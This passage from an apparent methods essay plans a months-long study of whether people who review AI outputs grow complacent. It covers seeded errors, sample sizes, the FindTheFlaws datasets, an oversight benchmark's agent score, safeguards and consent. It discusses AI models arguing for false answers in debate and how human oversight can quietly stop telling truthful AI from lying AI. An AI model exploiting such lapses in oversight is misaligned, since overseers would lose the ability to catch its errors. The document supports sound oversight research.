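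The model has two other weaknesses. It assumes that people change by the same amount every month, so it would describe a sudden drop in month 2 badly. Researchers could add a separate term for each month to check. It also covers only catches, and people could catch more errors simply by flagging everything. A related model includes the sound outputs from the bank:

z(probability of flagging) = −c + d' × Faulty

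Here Faulty is +½ for a faulty output and −½ for a sound one. For faulty outputs the equation gives z(sensitivity) = −c + d'/2, and for sound ones it gives z(1 − specificity) = −c − d'/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives d', as in the usual formula. Researchers can then add Month and Month × Faulty to the equation. The coefficient of Month shows whether reviewers are becoming more or less ready to flag outputs, and the coefficient of Month × Faulty shows whether they are getting better or worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones.

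### How many seeded errors?

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% between two periods. They accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If all the decisions are independent, the number of seeded errors they need in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

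The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. If 15 reviewers each check 100 outputs a day and 1% of those outputs contain seeded errors, together they see 15 seeded errors a day. They reach 300 seeded errors in 20 working days, or about a month.

Reviewing a hundred outputs a day is realistic for short answers but not for code. At 40 a day, each period takes ten weeks. At seven a day, it takes more than a year, so a software company would need more reviewers, a higher seeding rate or a less ambitious goal.

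If the decline is steady, using data from all six months makes it easier to detect. With 300 errors a month, comparing only the first and last months gives about 81% power, while fitting a straight line to all six months gives about 92%.

### When the decisions aren't independent

Twenty decisions by one person tell researchers less than 20 decisions by 20 people, because a careful reviewer tends to be careful every time. Statisticians call this clustering, and they multiply the sample size by a design effect:

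design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of errors per reviewer, and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. The reliability figures from Buser and colleagues imply a ρ of about 0.012 to 0.025 for airport officers. With 20 errors each, the design effect is 1.2 to 1.5, so 290 becomes roughly 360 to 425. People who review AI work may differ from one another more than trained and certified officers do. If the AI reviewers' true sensitivities have a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of ten percentage points, ρ is about 0.06 and the design effect is about 2.2.

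This correction applies when researchers compare different people, such as a debate group and a consultancy group. When they compare the same people in months 1 and 6, stable differences in skill cancel out, but differences in how much people decline still reduce power. If the average fall is ten points, with a standard deviation of ten points between reviewers, power with 15 reviewers drops from about 81% to 63%. To get back to 80%, researchers need about 23 reviewers with 20 errors each per period, or 15 reviewers with about 41 each.

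Decisions can also cluster by error. Preparing just 20 seeded errors a month and showing them to all 15 reviewers also gives 300 decisions, but if the errors vary in difficulty, one month's set may be much harder than another's. If the catch rate varies from error to error with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the change in sensitivity doubles from 3.5 points to about 7. Using a larger bank of errors and rotating the sets between months avoids this problem.

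Dropout reduces the sample and can distort the result. If researchers expect a fifth of the reviewers to leave, they need to recruit 19 to finish with 15. Suppose 15 reviewers start with an average sensitivity of 80%, and the three who later leave averaged 65%. The other 12 must have averaged 83.75%. If each of them falls by ten points, the average in the last month is 73.75%, which is only 6.25 points below the first month's average. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing each remaining reviewer with their own earlier results.

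Reviewers who leave because they have stopped caring are still a problem. Someone who starts approving everything in April and resigns in May contributes only a few weeks of bad results, so the study will underestimate how much accuracy declines. Researchers should at least ask people why they left and check whether their catch rates had been falling.

Testing whether debate keeps its advantage over time takes the most data, because researchers have to compare two changes in sensitivity instead of two averages. Suppose sensitivity stays at 80% with one method and falls from 80% to 70% with the other. Detecting that difference takes about 540 seeded errors per method in each period, which requires at least 28 reviewers per method if each reviewer gets 20 errors per period. Adding an unaided group of the same size brings the total to 84 reviewers.

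| Goal | Seeded errors needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a ten-point fall in one group, if everyone declines alike | 290 per period |
| Detect the same fall if individual declines vary widely | 460 per period with 23 reviewers, or 615 with 15 |
| Detect a ten-point gap between two methods in one period | 360 to 425 per method |
| Detect a ten-point change in the gap between two methods | At least 540 per method, per period |

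None of these designs would rank individual reviewers well. With 20 errors per reviewer and the airport's values of ρ, a monthly score has a reliability of about 0.2 to 0.33. Combining six months of errors raises it to between 0.6 and 0.75. A study of 15 people could show whether the team's average had fallen, but could hardly show whether the best performers in the first test were also the best at work.

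### Where could the errors come from?

Preparing the errors may be the hardest part. Each reviewer needs 20 a month, or 120 over six months, and they must all be realistic, easy enough to miss and certainly wrong.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets that could supply some of the material for such a test. They contain long answers to difficult questions. Experts have checked whether each answer is right and marked or described the errors, so researchers can see whether a reviewer rejected an answer because of an actual error or for a bad reason.

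| Dataset | Contents | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mostly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 inserted them and the researchers revised them |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical questions, 222 with a reliable answer | GPT-4's own mistakes |
| CELS | 452 arguments on law, surgery and Lojban | AI models argued for both the right and the wrong answer |
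| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 questions in biology, chemistry and physics | GPT-4 drafted them and experts made most of them subtler |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems, about half with a faulty solution | GPT-4 inserted bugs and test cases confirmed them |

Python650 has about 325 faulty programs, enough to give one reviewer 20 a month for 16 months without a repeat. But they are solutions to self-contained competition problems, so an engineer reviewing changes to a payroll system would notice one immediately. They are better suited to a study that hires people to judge such programs every day than to one in a working company.

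Most of the errors also came from GPT-4, whereas reviewers in 2026 have to catch the mistakes of much stronger models. The datasets are public too, so an AI adviser may have trained on the answers. Researchers could still apply the method to sound work from a current model. They would have a model insert a subtle fault, confirm the fault with a test and let an expert make it harder to find.

A long study can only use errors that experts are sure are errors, but expert checking takes a lot of time, and experts disagree. For the medical questions, two clinicians each spent a median of 29 minutes per question, or about 300 hours in total for the whole set. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer, and Recchia and colleagues marked them as unreliable.

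Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, contribute a way of scoring oversight methods rather than a supply of errors. They argue that a judge's accuracy is the wrong measure, because a judge who blindly believes a mostly truthful AI will be accurate without overseeing anything. Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much better an AI does by telling the truth:

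agent score difference = ln(belief in the AI when it argues for the true answer) − ln(belief in the AI when it argues for the false answer)

This score would be useful in a study over months, because it can reveal complacency that accuracy hides. In this invented example, the AI argues for the true answer 95% of the time:

| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's belief in the AI when it is right | 90% | 95% |
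| Judge's belief in the AI when it is wrong | 40% | 80% |
| Average probability the judge gives the true answer | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Agent score difference | 0.81 | 0.17 |

A judge could give the true answer a higher average probability in month 6 than in month 1, yet have almost stopped distinguishing a truthful AI from a lying one. To measure this, researchers would include some cases in which they had told the AI to argue for the wrong answer.

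The benchmark's own experiment used 100 primary-school maths questions and an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini. Debate did better than every other method Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried, but the experiment had no human judges or repeated sessions, so it can't show whether people would keep judging well. The software could still save work for anyone who wants to score human judges the same way each month.

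### Keeping seeded errors away from users

A projected bomb is harmless because it exists only on the screen, but a bug in a code change is real and may reach customers if the reviewer approves it.

The safest arrangement is to make each seeded change by adding a fault to a sound change and keeping the original. If the reviewer approves the faulty version, the software merges the sound one instead. If the reviewer rejects it, the sound version is resubmitted as the correction. Either way, the faulty code never enters the product, and the reviewer sees nothing unusual.

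One safeguard isn't enough in a study of this size. If 15 reviewers see 1,800 seeded errors in six months and miss a quarter of them, they approve 450. If the replacement fails once in 1,000 times, there is a 36% chance that at least one error gets through. A second, independent check before release, with the same failure rate, cuts that chance to about 0.05%. Researchers can also choose faults that would do little damage, such as a wrong total in an internal report, but reviewers may look for these less carefully than for security holes.

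The seeded errors could also spread beyond the review. A colleague might copy code from a change still under review, or an AI agent might use it as an example. A company that trains its models on reviewers' decisions has to remove the decisions about seeded errors first, or the models will learn to treat the faults reviewers missed as good work.

### Consent

Before reviewers agree to take part, researchers should tell them that some of their work will contain planted errors, but not which work or how much. Airport security officers likewise know that they are monitored through Threat Image Projection (TIP). Knowing this probably makes people more careful at first, so the study may overestimate how well an unmonitored team would do. To estimate this effect, researchers could give one group no planted errors and have experts recheck a sample of both groups' ordinary decisions. They would need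 a very large sample if natural errors are rare.

Individual results should stay with the researchers. In the EU, officers whose TIP scores fall below a threshold must take extra training, and some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores. Such consequences give people a reason to look for planted errors in particular. They also make it hard to refuse a manager's request to take part. In their three-month study of tutors overseeing an AI learning assistant, Faas and colleagues were not part of the team that ran the course, so that the tutors could speak openly.

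The people whose data appear in the outputs also need protection. The students in that study learned at the start that tutors would review their conversations with the AI. They could decline to have their data used in the research, or withdraw consent later, and the tutors saw no names. People whose data appear in a study of medical or legal advice would need at least this much protection.

### Cheaper versions

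If the full study is too expensive, the best way to cut its cost is probably to seed errors only in months 1 and 6. A group of 15 reviewers would then need 600 seeded errors instead of 1,800, and would spend the four months in between doing their normal work, without extra errors to keep them alert. Researchers would learn whether accuracy fell, but not when.

A one-month study could give the same seeded errors to people who have done the job for different lengths of time. If veterans catch fewer than newcomers, they may have become complacent, but the company may also have hired better people recently or promoted its best reviewers out of the job. Researchers can't use random assignment to rule out these other explanations, because they can't randomly assign people years of experience.

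A company introducing an AI adviser could give it to some teams first and seed errors in every team's work. It could then compare how much accuracy changes in teams with and without the adviser, which is the difference-in-differences method that Yang and colleagues suggest for audits. This requires little beyond the seeded errors, provided that managers don't choose the most enthusiastic teams to go first.

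The cheapest option is to repeat a short test every few months, without seeding faults into reviewers' regular work. This can show whether reviewers are losing the ability to find faults, but not whether they still use that ability in their regular work, because they know when they are being tested.
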